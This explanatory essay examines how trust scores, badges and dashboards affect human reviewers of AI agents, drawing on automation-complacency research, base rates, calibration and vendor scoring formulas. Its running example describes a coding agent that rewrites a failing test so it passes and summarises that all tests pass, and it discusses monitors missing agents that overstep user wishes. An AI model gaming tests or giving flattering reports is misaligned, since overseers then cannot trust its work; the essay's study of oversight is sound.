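# Trust scores, dashboards and automation complacency in the oversight of AI agents

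## What reviewers of AI agents do, and what a trust score adds

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. It plans, calls tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or gets stuck. A reviewer is the person who must approve, reject or audit what the agent did or proposes to do. The record of the agent's steps, called its trace, is usually long and tedious to read, so software makers show reviewers something shorter first, often a trust score. A trust score is a single number or grade for how safe or reliable an agent, a run or an action is.

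The worry about such scores is older than AI agents. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. Most of the terms for describing how a score affects a reviewer come from that work. There is little direct evidence about people overseeing agents, and it is recent.

### One run, from request to approval

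In an invented but ordinary case, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to stop the site from logging customers out after ten minutes. The agent searches the code, edits three files and runs the tests. One test fails because the agent's edit has stopped password changes from ending every open session on the account. The agent rewrites the test so that it passes, runs all the tests again, and opens a pull request, a set of changes that someone must accept before they join the shared code.

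A colleague opens the page and sees a score of 92, a green badge and a two-sentence summary: sessions now last 24 hours, and all tests pass. Both sentences are true. The colleague scrolls through the changed files, notices nothing odd and approves. The change lets a thief who has broken into a customer's account stay logged in after the customer changes the password.

Nobody hid anything here. The rewritten test was in the trace and in the list of changed files, but nothing on the screen gave the colleague a reason to look for it. The 92 may even have been a fair number. Suppose that, of every hundred runs with that score, about 92 turn out well. Then the score has what statisticians call calibration, and this run was simply one of the other eight. (Whether a given product's 92 means anything of the kind depends on how its maker computes it.)

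### Three review tasks and four kinds of display

The colleague was judging a finished run. Reviewers also approve single actions while an agent works, and some watch many agents at once.

In an approval prompt, the agent stops and asks a person to allow a single action, such as a shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve single prompts by reflex. In August 2026, it began making an automatic check the default on several subscription plans. The check blocks risky actions and lets safe ones go ahead. This mostly shifts the reviewer's work rather than removing it. At some of the companies Anthropic describes, engineers now receive finished pull requests instead of a stream of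 prompts.

Some products on the market have displays for finished runs that closely resemble the one in the invented case. Greptile, an automated code reviewer, posts a plain-language summary on each pull request with a confidence score from 0 to 5, which the company says shows "at a glance" whether the change is ready to merge. A beta feature described in Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* also lets the tool approve changes in place of a reviewer if it rates them low-risk and scores them 5 out of 5.

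Watching many agents differs from watching one because the reviewer must first decide which agent to look at. GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control* describes a single screen where a person assigns tasks across several code repositories, follows live logs, pauses or restarts a run, and jumps to the resulting pull requests. The logs appear beside the overview and the changed files, according to GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025), which makes them easy to check but doesn't ensure that anyone reads them.

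The displays themselves come in a few forms, and each throws away something different:

- A number lets a reviewer rank runs and set a cut-off, but leaves out the reasons.
- A badge or traffic light throws away most of the number as well. If green starts at 70, a 71 and a 92 look the same.
- A summary keeps some of the content, and whoever or whatever wrote it has chosen what to drop. In the session case it dropped the one fact that mattered.
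- A dashboard gathers scores, charts and alerts about one or many agents on a screen, and its layout largely settles what people look at first.

Products mix these freely. The colleague had a number, a badge and a summary on one page.

### Complacency, bias and the errors they produce

Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find three common elements. A person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. On their reading, the core of complacency is attention shifting from the automated task to whatever the person is doing by hand. Moving the display doesn't necessarily bring that attention back. In two experiments they cite, complacency persisted even when researchers put the monitoring task in the middle of the screen.

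Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows automated advice that is wrong.

Commission errors, omission errors and complacency are hard to separate in practice. With one click, the colleague accepted a green badge on a bad run, which is a commission error, and overlooked a rewritten test that the summary left out, which is an omission error. The cause may have been complacency, if the colleague had a deadline and wanted to get back to other work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency and bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's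 attention. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent bias. This evidence comes from older kinds of automation and decision aids, so applying it to agents is an inference, though reviewers of agents usually have other work waiting.

Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, distinguish between assuming all is well when there is no alarm and doing what an alarm calls for. People who see a system miss problems start monitoring it more closely, while people who see many false alarms start verifying each alarm before they act. If this holds for trust scores, a maker can't solve the problem by making the green badge harder to get. Fewer bad runs would turn green, but more good runs would turn amber, and reviewers would learn to take amber less seriously.

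### Telling good runs from bad ones

Researchers sort a reviewer's decisions into four outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the run | Reviewer approves the run |
|---|---|---|
| **The run is bad** | Hit | Miss |
| **The run is good** | False alarm | Correct approval |

A reviewer's decisions depend on sensitivity and the response criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells bad runs from good ones, regardless of which way the reviewer leans. The response criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before calling a run bad. Researchers can calculate both measures, but only if they have the rates of both hits and false alarms.

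Suppose that 10 out of 100 runs are bad. A strict reviewer flags 9 of the bad runs, but also 45 of the 90 good ones. A lenient reviewer flags 5 of the bad runs and only 9 of the good ones. By the standard measure of sensitivity, the two are equally able to distinguish bad runs from good ones, and differ only in how readily they flag a run. A display that turns strict reviewers into lenient ones reduces false alarms from 45 to 9, but lets through four more bad runs. A display that improved sensitivity would produce a reviewer who flags 9 of the bad runs and only 9 of the good ones.

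Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, a hit rate of 13.6%, while the company's automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. But Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands (the false-alarm rate), so we can't tell whether those who approved the dangerous command read it and saw no danger or had settled into saying yes. The second explanation looks more likely, since the commands were clearly dangerous. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, which may have made them more careless than they would be at work. The study did not test a trust score, so it is direct evidence only about approval prompts.

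### Calibrated trust

Trust is separate from what a reviewer decides. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Here "agent" can mean a machine or a human being. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on factors such as workload and self-confidence. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in a system but still chose to work by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on poor automation, particularly when they were busy. Asking reviewers whether they trust a dashboard is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they opened and what they approved.

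Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. When trust is too high, people over-rely on the system and accept wrong output. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust is too low, people under-rely on the system and reject correct output, as some paper mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers.

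Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for particular tasks. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment or to the system as a whole. Suppose an agent gets page layout right 99% of the time and login security right 70% of the time. If three quarters of its work is layout and the rest is login security, its overall success rate is about 92%. A reviewer who trusts it "about 92%" on everything will trust its login changes far too much. Calibrated trust has to vary case by case, and a single score for the whole agent doesn't give a reviewer the information to do that.

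Lee and See also distinguish three bases for trust in a system: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. A score alone gives information about performance at best. They report that trust with only one basis tends to be volatile, so a reviewer who sees only the score may go from believing it to ignoring it after one unexpected failure. Applying their finding to trust scores is a guess, since their review draws on research about trust between people and trust in earlier automation.

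### When less checking is the right response

Merritt and colleagues note that when an automated aid is very reliable, it may be quite rational to check it less and attend to other tasks. They also report a dispute over how to recognise complacency. Some researchers infer it only after an error has occurred, which is close to circular because the error itself is used as evidence of complacency. Others would compare the person's checking with an optimal rate. This makes more sense, but for AI agents someone would first have to work out how often runs with a given score fail and how much harm a failure does. Similarly, a 97% approval rate does not by itself show complacency, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

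A valid score, meaning one that is lower for bad runs than for good ones, should change where reviewers look. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for twenty runs. Without a score, each run gets three minutes. With a valid score, the reviewer might spend half a minute on each of the sixteen high-scoring runs and thirteen minutes on each of the four low-scoring ones. The sixteen get far less checking than before, but the hour is better spent. The reviewer might also spend half a minute on all twenty and finish in ten minutes, which would look very efficient on a chart of average review time. Any evaluation of an oversight display therefore needs to establish whether it redirects checking or only reduces it. If the score is not valid, redirecting doesn't help either, because the thirteen minutes go to the wrong runs.

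### What overseeing does to the overseer

Even a display that redirects attention well may make the reviewer worse at the job over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem, and it discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so the person who takes over is out of practice when the job is hardest. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm stops working properly. The same question applies to a trust score. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the human who has to check them faces what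 Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Plant operators are an imperfect comparison for reviewers of agents. An operator has to react while the process runs, whereas someone judging a finished run can read the trace as slowly as they like. The comparison is much closer for reviewers who approve single actions or watch many agents.

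Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent have to do their own work while guarding against the agent's mistakes, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. Users drift into approving it without much attention. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills fresh, so they get worse at recognising errors when they do look. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and, like the colleague who approved the session change, assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

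They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use approvals as a signal for training and evaluating agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training may lead agents to write more summaries like that, and later reviewers will see even less to make them stop and check.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The objection most relevant to trust scores is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will fix the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that users rarely examine each detail of an explanation closely, that explanations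 can be wrong or anchor the reader's judgement, and that no interface fully deals with the fatigue of a long session.

Anthropic's study directly supports the claim that people approve dangerous commands without stopping. The claim about lasting loss of skill rests more on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, including brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the training loop "potential", and so far it is only a reasonable extrapolation from Bainbridge.

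## How a trust score is made and what it hides

The 92 on the colleague's screen combines several measurements. Someone chose what to measure, put the results on a common scale, decided how much each should count, added them up, and picked the value at which the badge turns green. Makers of trust scores differ on all of these choices, and nobody can tell from the number alone which choices a maker made.

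### What goes into a score

Trust scores for agents mostly draw on test results, past success at tasks, recorded rule violations, and ratings from another language model, called a judge. Any of these inputs can be wrong before they are averaged.

An agent's past successes can be weaker evidence for a trust score than they look. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 passes that agents had recorded on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The researchers re-ran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, traced where each answer had come from, compared the agent's closing claim with what it had done, and ran each task five times. Only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) cleared every check. The other 65 were not necessarily fraudulent, because a pass also fell short if its grader couldn't be re-run or if the repeats gave different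 results. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of tasks gave results in more than one band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs, so a single success may be partly luck and is weak evidence about the next attempt.

A judge model can score its own runs. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) scored the runs of five language models and used one of the five as the judge, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

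### Three scores now on offer

Microsoft's AgentMesh, software for identifying and controlling a company's agents, gives each agent a score from 0 to 1000. The formula appears in Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*:

score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

Each part also runs from 0 to 1000. A policy violation takes 50 points off compliance, which lowers the total by 17.5. An anomaly, such as unexpected tool use, takes 200 points off behaviour, which lowers the total by 50. Valid credentials and a verified sponsor raise the identity part, but they have little bearing on how well the agent does its job. Agents with 700 or more count as "trusted", and those with 900 or more as "verified partners".

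Microsoft discloses a lot here, but its documents are inconsistent. The guide's sample report lists parts of 900, 700, 650 and 800 with a total of 750, while the formula gives 772.5, though this may just be a careless example. *AgentMesh Identity and Trust*, a Microsoft specification for the same software, has a different formula with five parts, under which an agent with zero for security and full marks for everything else gets 750 and is still "trusted". The "standard" tier starts at 500 in the guide but at 400 in *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a Microsoft tutorial.

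The tutorial also explains that each successful task earns the agent a perfect mark for both policy compliance and output quality, so the agent that rewrote the failing test in the session case would have earned credit for following the rules.

Collibra, which sells software for cataloguing and governing company data, also publishes its formula. Its *AI trust score* is a weighted average of factors, each scored from 0 to 100. For a version of an agent, the factors are documentation, lifecycle stage, data integrity and operational health. Documentation earns full marks if the agent has an owner, a description and a link to a use case. The lifecycle factor rises as staff move the agent's status forward. Collibra's *Interpreting and improving the AI trust score of an asset* warns customers not to advance the status early just to inflate the score. Data integrity depends on whether someone has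 linked and labelled the agent's data.

Only operational health measures what the agent does. It is the share of monitoring checks, including ratings by judge models, that the agent passed over the last seven days. Without monitoring data, Collibra leaves this factor out of the average. With equal weights and full marks on the other three factors, an agent that passes 70% of its checks scores 92.5, while an unmonitored agent scores 100. Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings* explains that the customer's administrator sets the weights and the red, orange and green ranges. The same agent could therefore be green at one company and orange at another.

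UiPath, an office automation company, discloses much less. According to its *Agent review (Preview)*, an assistant called Autopilot checks an agent against UiPath's guidance on building agents and grades it from A to F. The grade depends on the number and severity of the issues Autopilot finds, but UiPath gives no formula or cut-offs. Autopilot can then fix the issues and grade the agent again, so a higher grade may show only that the agent now fits Autopilot's checks better.

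None of the three companies' guides to these scores reports whether agents with higher scores later fail less often. Microsoft's guide has "calibration" in its title, but there the word means choosing starting scores and thresholds.

### Averages and worst components

Even with accurate inputs, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a maker scores an agent 98 for task success, 99 for tone, 97 for tests passed and 70 for permission compliance, which is how often the agent stays within what it is allowed to do. Task success has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each:

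0.4 × 98 + 0.2 × 99 + 0.2 × 97 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4

If green starts at 90, this agent is green, and its permission compliance score could fall to 58 before the badge changed colour. Because tone and permission compliance have equal weights, swapping their scores does not change the total. A rude agent that respects its permissions gets the same 92.4 as a polite agent that ignores them.

If the score were simply the lowest component, both agents would score 70. That would expose the weakness but still treat rudeness and exceeding permissions alike. AgentPex, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), uses either the weighted average or the lowest component its makers labeled critical, whichever is smaller. If permission compliance is critical and tone isn't, the polite agent that exceeds its permissions scores 70 and the rude agent still scores 92.4.

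Nag and colleagues use a cap instead. Their composite has ten components, and security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with zero for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. They therefore cap the total at 30 if security or either of two other components scores 29.9 or below. Because of the cap, raising security from 29.9 to 30 lifts the total from 30 to 94.4 when every other component scores 100. Nag and colleagues say they have not yet calibrated their weights empirically.

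Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, also advises against plain averages and recommends letting a low score on essential components dominate the total. The specification is one person's draft proposal for exchanging trust scores between organisations, not an agreed standard. Hood also recommends publishing the method, but calls the computation of scores the provider's "intellectual property", so a provider could follow the draft and still keep the details secret.

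Worst-component rules have a drawback too, because noisy measurements can give sound runs low scores. If each of ten components reads falsely low on 5% of sound runs, and these errors are independent, about 40% of sound runs will have at least one false low reading. Reviewers would then learn to discount low scores, as they would an overused amber badge.

### What a green badge adds

To know what a badge means, a reviewer needs the base rate, which is how often failures occur among all the cases reviewed. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. Over a million runs, this gives:

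| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Harmless** | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

About 1.8% of the flagged runs are harmful, so a reviewer who opens them all will read about 55 harmless runs for each harmful one. Among the unflagged runs, about 1 in 9,500 is harmful.

Before the monitor ran, anyone who knew the base rate could already be 99.9% sure that a given run was harmless. A green badge raises this to about 99.99%. That cuts the risk by a factor of more than nine, which matters a great deal over a million runs. But a reviewer can't learn this by noticing that green runs nearly always turn out fine, because a broken monitor that showed green for every run would be right 99.9% of the time.

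How likely a flag is to be correct depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automatic check in its coding agent blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had dangerously overstepped what the user wanted. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, about one block in six would be correct. That share is nearly ten times the invented monitor's, even though Anthropic's check misses more of the harmful cases. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

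### What a clean record can show

Another common source of high scores is a long run of successes, which is weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent fails at a rate *p* and its runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean runs are only just enough to rule out a rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

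Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives almost the same bound, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. An agent that causes harm once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without causing any.

Microsoft's compliance score covers at least the last 1,000 actions. If an agent has taken 1,000 actions without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is about two violations a week for an agent that takes 100 actions a day.

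All of this assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that someone notices every failure. The shop's records would list the session change as a success until a customer complained.

### Score calibration and how it gets lost

To find out what a score means, an evaluator has to compare it with outcomes. For a score meant to be a probability, the standard check is a reliability diagram. The evaluator sorts finished runs into groups by score, works out what share of each group turned out well, and plots that share against the group's average score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If 500 runs scored about 90% but only 390 turned out well, their point sits at 78%, below the diagonal, and the score is overconfident.

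A trust score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone choose which runs to read. If 92% of all runs turn out well, a maker could achieve perfect calibration by giving every run a score of 92.

A score of 750 out of 1,000 isn't a probability, so it can't be checked for calibration as a probability can. Its maker could still publish how often agents in each tier went on to cause trouble. SecurityScorecard, which grades companies on computer security, says a company with an F is 13.8 times more likely to suffer a breach than one with an A. This is the vendor's own figure, and without the underlying breach rates a reader can't tell how likely a company with an F is to be breached, but it does link the grades to actual breaches.

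A calibrated score can become miscalibrated when the agent is given harder work, even if the agent and the formula stay the same. Suppose that 80% of the runs scoring 90 are routine, and 95% of those turn out well, while the other 20% are difficult, and 70% of those turn out well. Overall, 90% of the runs turn out well, which matches the score. The team comes to trust the agent and gives it harder work, until half of the runs scoring 90 are difficult. The displayed score is still 90, but only 82.5% of these runs now turn out well.

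Replacing the language model behind an agent can do the same, because the new model may make mistakes that the existing tests don't catch. The score also continues to reflect the old model's results. Under Microsoft's specification, each part of the score is updated with a moving average in which the newest result normally counts for a tenth, so five results after a change of model, about 59% of the score would still come from the old one.

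The makers of trust scores also revise their formulas. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates AI systems from 0 to 100 with a tool called RiskRubric. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced that the tool would now cover agents, that the weight of security would fall from 25% to 20%, and that "excessive agency" would replace the vendor's reputation as a component. A system's score could therefore change even if the system stayed the same, and anyone using a reliability diagram for the old scores would need a new one.

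### Disagreement about what is risky

A reliability diagram also needs an agreed outcome to plot. Whether an agent deleted a customer's files is a question of fact, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it should have asked before installing a software package.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure this disagreement by having three raters sort 125 agent actions into safe, needing approval, and blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually called moderate. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45.

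However, the raters were a language model playing three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Turan chose personas with different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was built in, and deliberately filled the set with hard cases. We therefore can't use the 0.52 to estimate how often human reviewers would disagree about an ordinary day's actions. The result does show that a change in risk tolerance alone can move a large share of borderline actions from one label to another.

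People who agree on the probability of harm can still disagree about when to stop an action. In Turan's scheme, letting through an action that should have been blocked counts as 50 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If every action is one or the other, and stopping either kind is equally bad, it makes sense to stop any action with more than a 2% chance of being one that should be blocked. If the ratio were 5 to 1, the cut-off would be 20%. Microsoft's guide leaves this choice to customers. It suggests that an agent should need a score of 800 to deploy software under conservative settings, 700 under moderate ones and 500 under permissive ones. A green badge thus depends partly on someone's view of acceptable risk, which the reviewer may not share.

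### The case for a single score

Despite these problems, a single number is useful. A reviewer with fifty finished runs has to choose which to read first, and ranking them means combining the evidence somehow. The invented monitor is excellent for choosing what to read, even though 98% of its flags are wrong. A team that reads only the flagged runs will read about 5% of the total and see 90% of the harmful ones.

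Single scores also make comparison easier. Nag and colleagues built their composite because ten separate scores are difficult to compare across many agents, and Catteddu argues that RiskRubric's grades help organisations decide what to buy and deploy. A formula with a fixed threshold also gives the same answer each time, whereas reviewers may weigh the same ten components differently from one another or from one day to the next. If the maker publishes the weights, people can at least argue about them.

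In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that no single metric is enough to understand how an agent behaves. They use twelve metrics, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and find that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. Someone looking only at success rates would miss that. Sediqin and colleagues do not average their four checks, because a wrong answer, an unearned pass, a false claim and an unstable result call for different responses.

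The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A single number is fine for ordering a queue, as long as a very bad result on something critical can override it. To decide whether to approve a run, a reviewer also has to know what went wrong and how badly. Nag and colleagues try to serve both purposes by reporting all ten components alongside the composite, though a reviewer who has already seen a score of 92 may not look at them.

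## Why reviewers check less as approvals pile up and failures stay rare

A reviewer who sees a trust score of 92 and reads no further has usually watched many earlier runs with high scores turn out fine. Long before anyone had to approve an AI agent's shell commands, psychologists using flight simulators, X-ray images and pop-up windows found that people check less when other work competes for their attention, when failures are rare, and when they have clicked through the same sort of prompt many times. Whether they check too little depends on how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, and how much time and effort a check takes.

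### A green light that stayed on

The best-known experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people over four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person steered a target into the middle of a window and moved fuel between tanks while a computer monitored a set of gauges for faults. The person also had to catch any fault the computer missed.

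An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes this set-up in more detail and covers 24 participants. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted out of place. When the computer detected the fault, it lit a red warning and fixed it within four seconds. When it missed the fault, a green "OK" light above the gauges stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

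For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. For some of these, it caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute block, and for the rest it caught 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone was told to concentrate on steering and fuel but keep an eye on the computer, because it wasn't completely reliable.

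The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, the people with steady automation were catching far fewer of the computer's misses. Their detection rate stayed low, while those with varying automation were catching more than 80% after the fourth block. People who watched the gauges without the computer's help detected over 70% of faults, according to a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

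How reliable the steady computer was made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. The 1992 report explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. If the device's behavior keeps changing, the view doesn't harden. In the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic detection. The people who had had steady automation then improved but still didn't catch up with the others.

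The "OK" light closely matches the green badge on the session change, since both stayed green during a failure that someone had to find unaided. But failures in this experiment were not rare, as even the better computer missed a fault about every five minutes. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99% reliable or better. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The result is about steady behaviour, and other research is needed to show what happens when failures become rare.

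### Attention goes to the other work

In a second experiment, the gauges were the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation was steady or varying. This suggests that too much trust in the computer alone doesn't explain the earlier misses, because it should have caused people to miss failures here too.

This result is a large part of the evidence for the account in Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which treats complacency as a shift of attention to other tasks. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention. If they neglect the steering, they see the target drift away, but if they neglect the automated gauges, nearly always nothing happens, because the computer deals with the fault. Their attention therefore shifts towards the manual work, which can be rational if the automation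 is reliable enough. However, when a skipped check does no harm, the person can't tell from the outcome whether it was safe to skip.

Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues cite work in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Gouraud and colleagues cite studies in which people using automation looked at the raw information less often than people doing the same job by hand.

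Attention can also drift away from the work. In one simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots were more likely to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead when the automation did more of the flying and they weren't interacting with it. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that mind wandering and complacency are closely linked, but they can't say which leads to the other.

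If the attention account carries over to agents, a developer with a half-finished feature of their own will check an agent's pull request less well than they would with nothing else to do. Making review someone's only job for a while might help, but the evidence from the pilots gives reason to doubt that it would help for long, especially if almost everything in the queue is fine.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

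Radiologists and baggage screeners usually search for things that aren't there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later studies have found it in searches for weapons, skin lesions and driving hazards.

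The low-prevalence effect also affects professional searchers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

People are even more likely to miss targets that are rarer still. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these very rare items, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared. Likewise, a reviewer who often sends back an agent's clumsy code may spot that quickly but still miss a rewritten test, because hardly any agent rewrites one.

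Researchers have proposed several reasons for the effect, and for someone reviewing an agent they would look quite different:

- People give up sooner. The reviewer approves the run without ever opening the file that contains the rewritten test.
- People need more evidence before they call something a target, which is a change in the response criterion. The reviewer sees the rewritten test and decides that it's probably fine.
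- People's eyes are less drawn to the features of things they rarely look for. The reviewer scrolls past the test because nothing about it stands out.

Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to reduce the effect. When an eye tracker showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet, they still didn't search more thoroughly. Neither making people wait before answering nor splitting the image in half got rid of the effect. Filming people as they searched made them more accurate overall, but they still did worse on rare targets. The evidence on having two people search the same image is mixed.

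People's beliefs about how common targets are seem to affect their ability to find them a great deal. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, people found more of the rare targets when extra targets made them think targets were common, even though the real ones were as rare as before. This is the idea behind training reviewers with known failures. A green badge could plausibly make reviewers miss more failures by leading them to think failures are even rarer than they are.

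A good monitor also makes the harmful runs it misses harder for a person to find, because it leaves so few of them among the unflagged runs. In the base-rate example, about 1 unflagged run in 9,500 was harmful, some fourteen times rarer than the 0.15% mark for very rare items in the game. The monitor is still worth using because so few harmful runs get past it, but a person reading unflagged runs shouldn't be relied on to catch them. Reading a trace is also different from looking for a shape in a picture, so the game's figures won't carry over, even if the direction of the effect does.

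### Clicking through prompts

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly. It is a different problem from rarity, because a person can habituate even to a prompt that matters fairly often, as long as it always looks the same and clicking "yes" always dismisses it.

Habits from one kind of prompt can also spread to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of several versions of a consent dialog. They used response times and visits to the help page to judge whether users had thought about their answers. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary.

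This was a field experiment with real users, which makes it more convincing than most laboratory work on the subject. However, it studied consent to terms, where few people expect anything bad to happen. It suggests that reviewers may bring existing habits to approval prompts. A developer who installs a coding agent today has already seen years of licence agreements and cookie banners, and an approval prompt with a large "yes" button looks rather like one of those.

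Another weakness of most laboratory studies of security dialogs is that a careless click has no consequences for the participant. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) tested whether this matters in an online study of 1,236 people. They first repeated an earlier experiment in which people dismissed a series of simulated security dialogs until the message changed and called for a different answer. They then introduced a small bonus for clicking through each harmless warning, but participants who clicked through a genuine one lost all the bonus money they had earned.

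People made significantly fewer wrong clicks when money was at stake, and larger bonuses had a stronger effect. Their first loss also changed how they behaved afterwards, though only slightly. Habituation still affected their decisions. Busse and colleagues point out that the dialogs were the participants' main task, whereas a security dialog at work interrupts something else. If the attention account is right, the interruption should make habituation worse. So experiments with nothing at stake probably exaggerate how careless people are, but real stakes don't eliminate habituation.

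### How often a reviewer should check

Moray and Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, objected to much of the research on complacency. They argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without a standard for how often the operator should check. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks as often as they should will still miss some failures between checks.

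In the flight simulation, a fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who glanced at the gauges every twenty seconds would miss half of the computer's failures, however alert they were at each glance. Whether that is often enough depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with letting the target drift, and the experimenters had told people to concentrate on the target.

The 1992 report contains a partial answer. Participants with varying automation caught more failures, yet they steered and managed fuel about as well as the others. It seems that participants with steady automation could have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at steering or managing fuel. With only 24 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline in those tasks.

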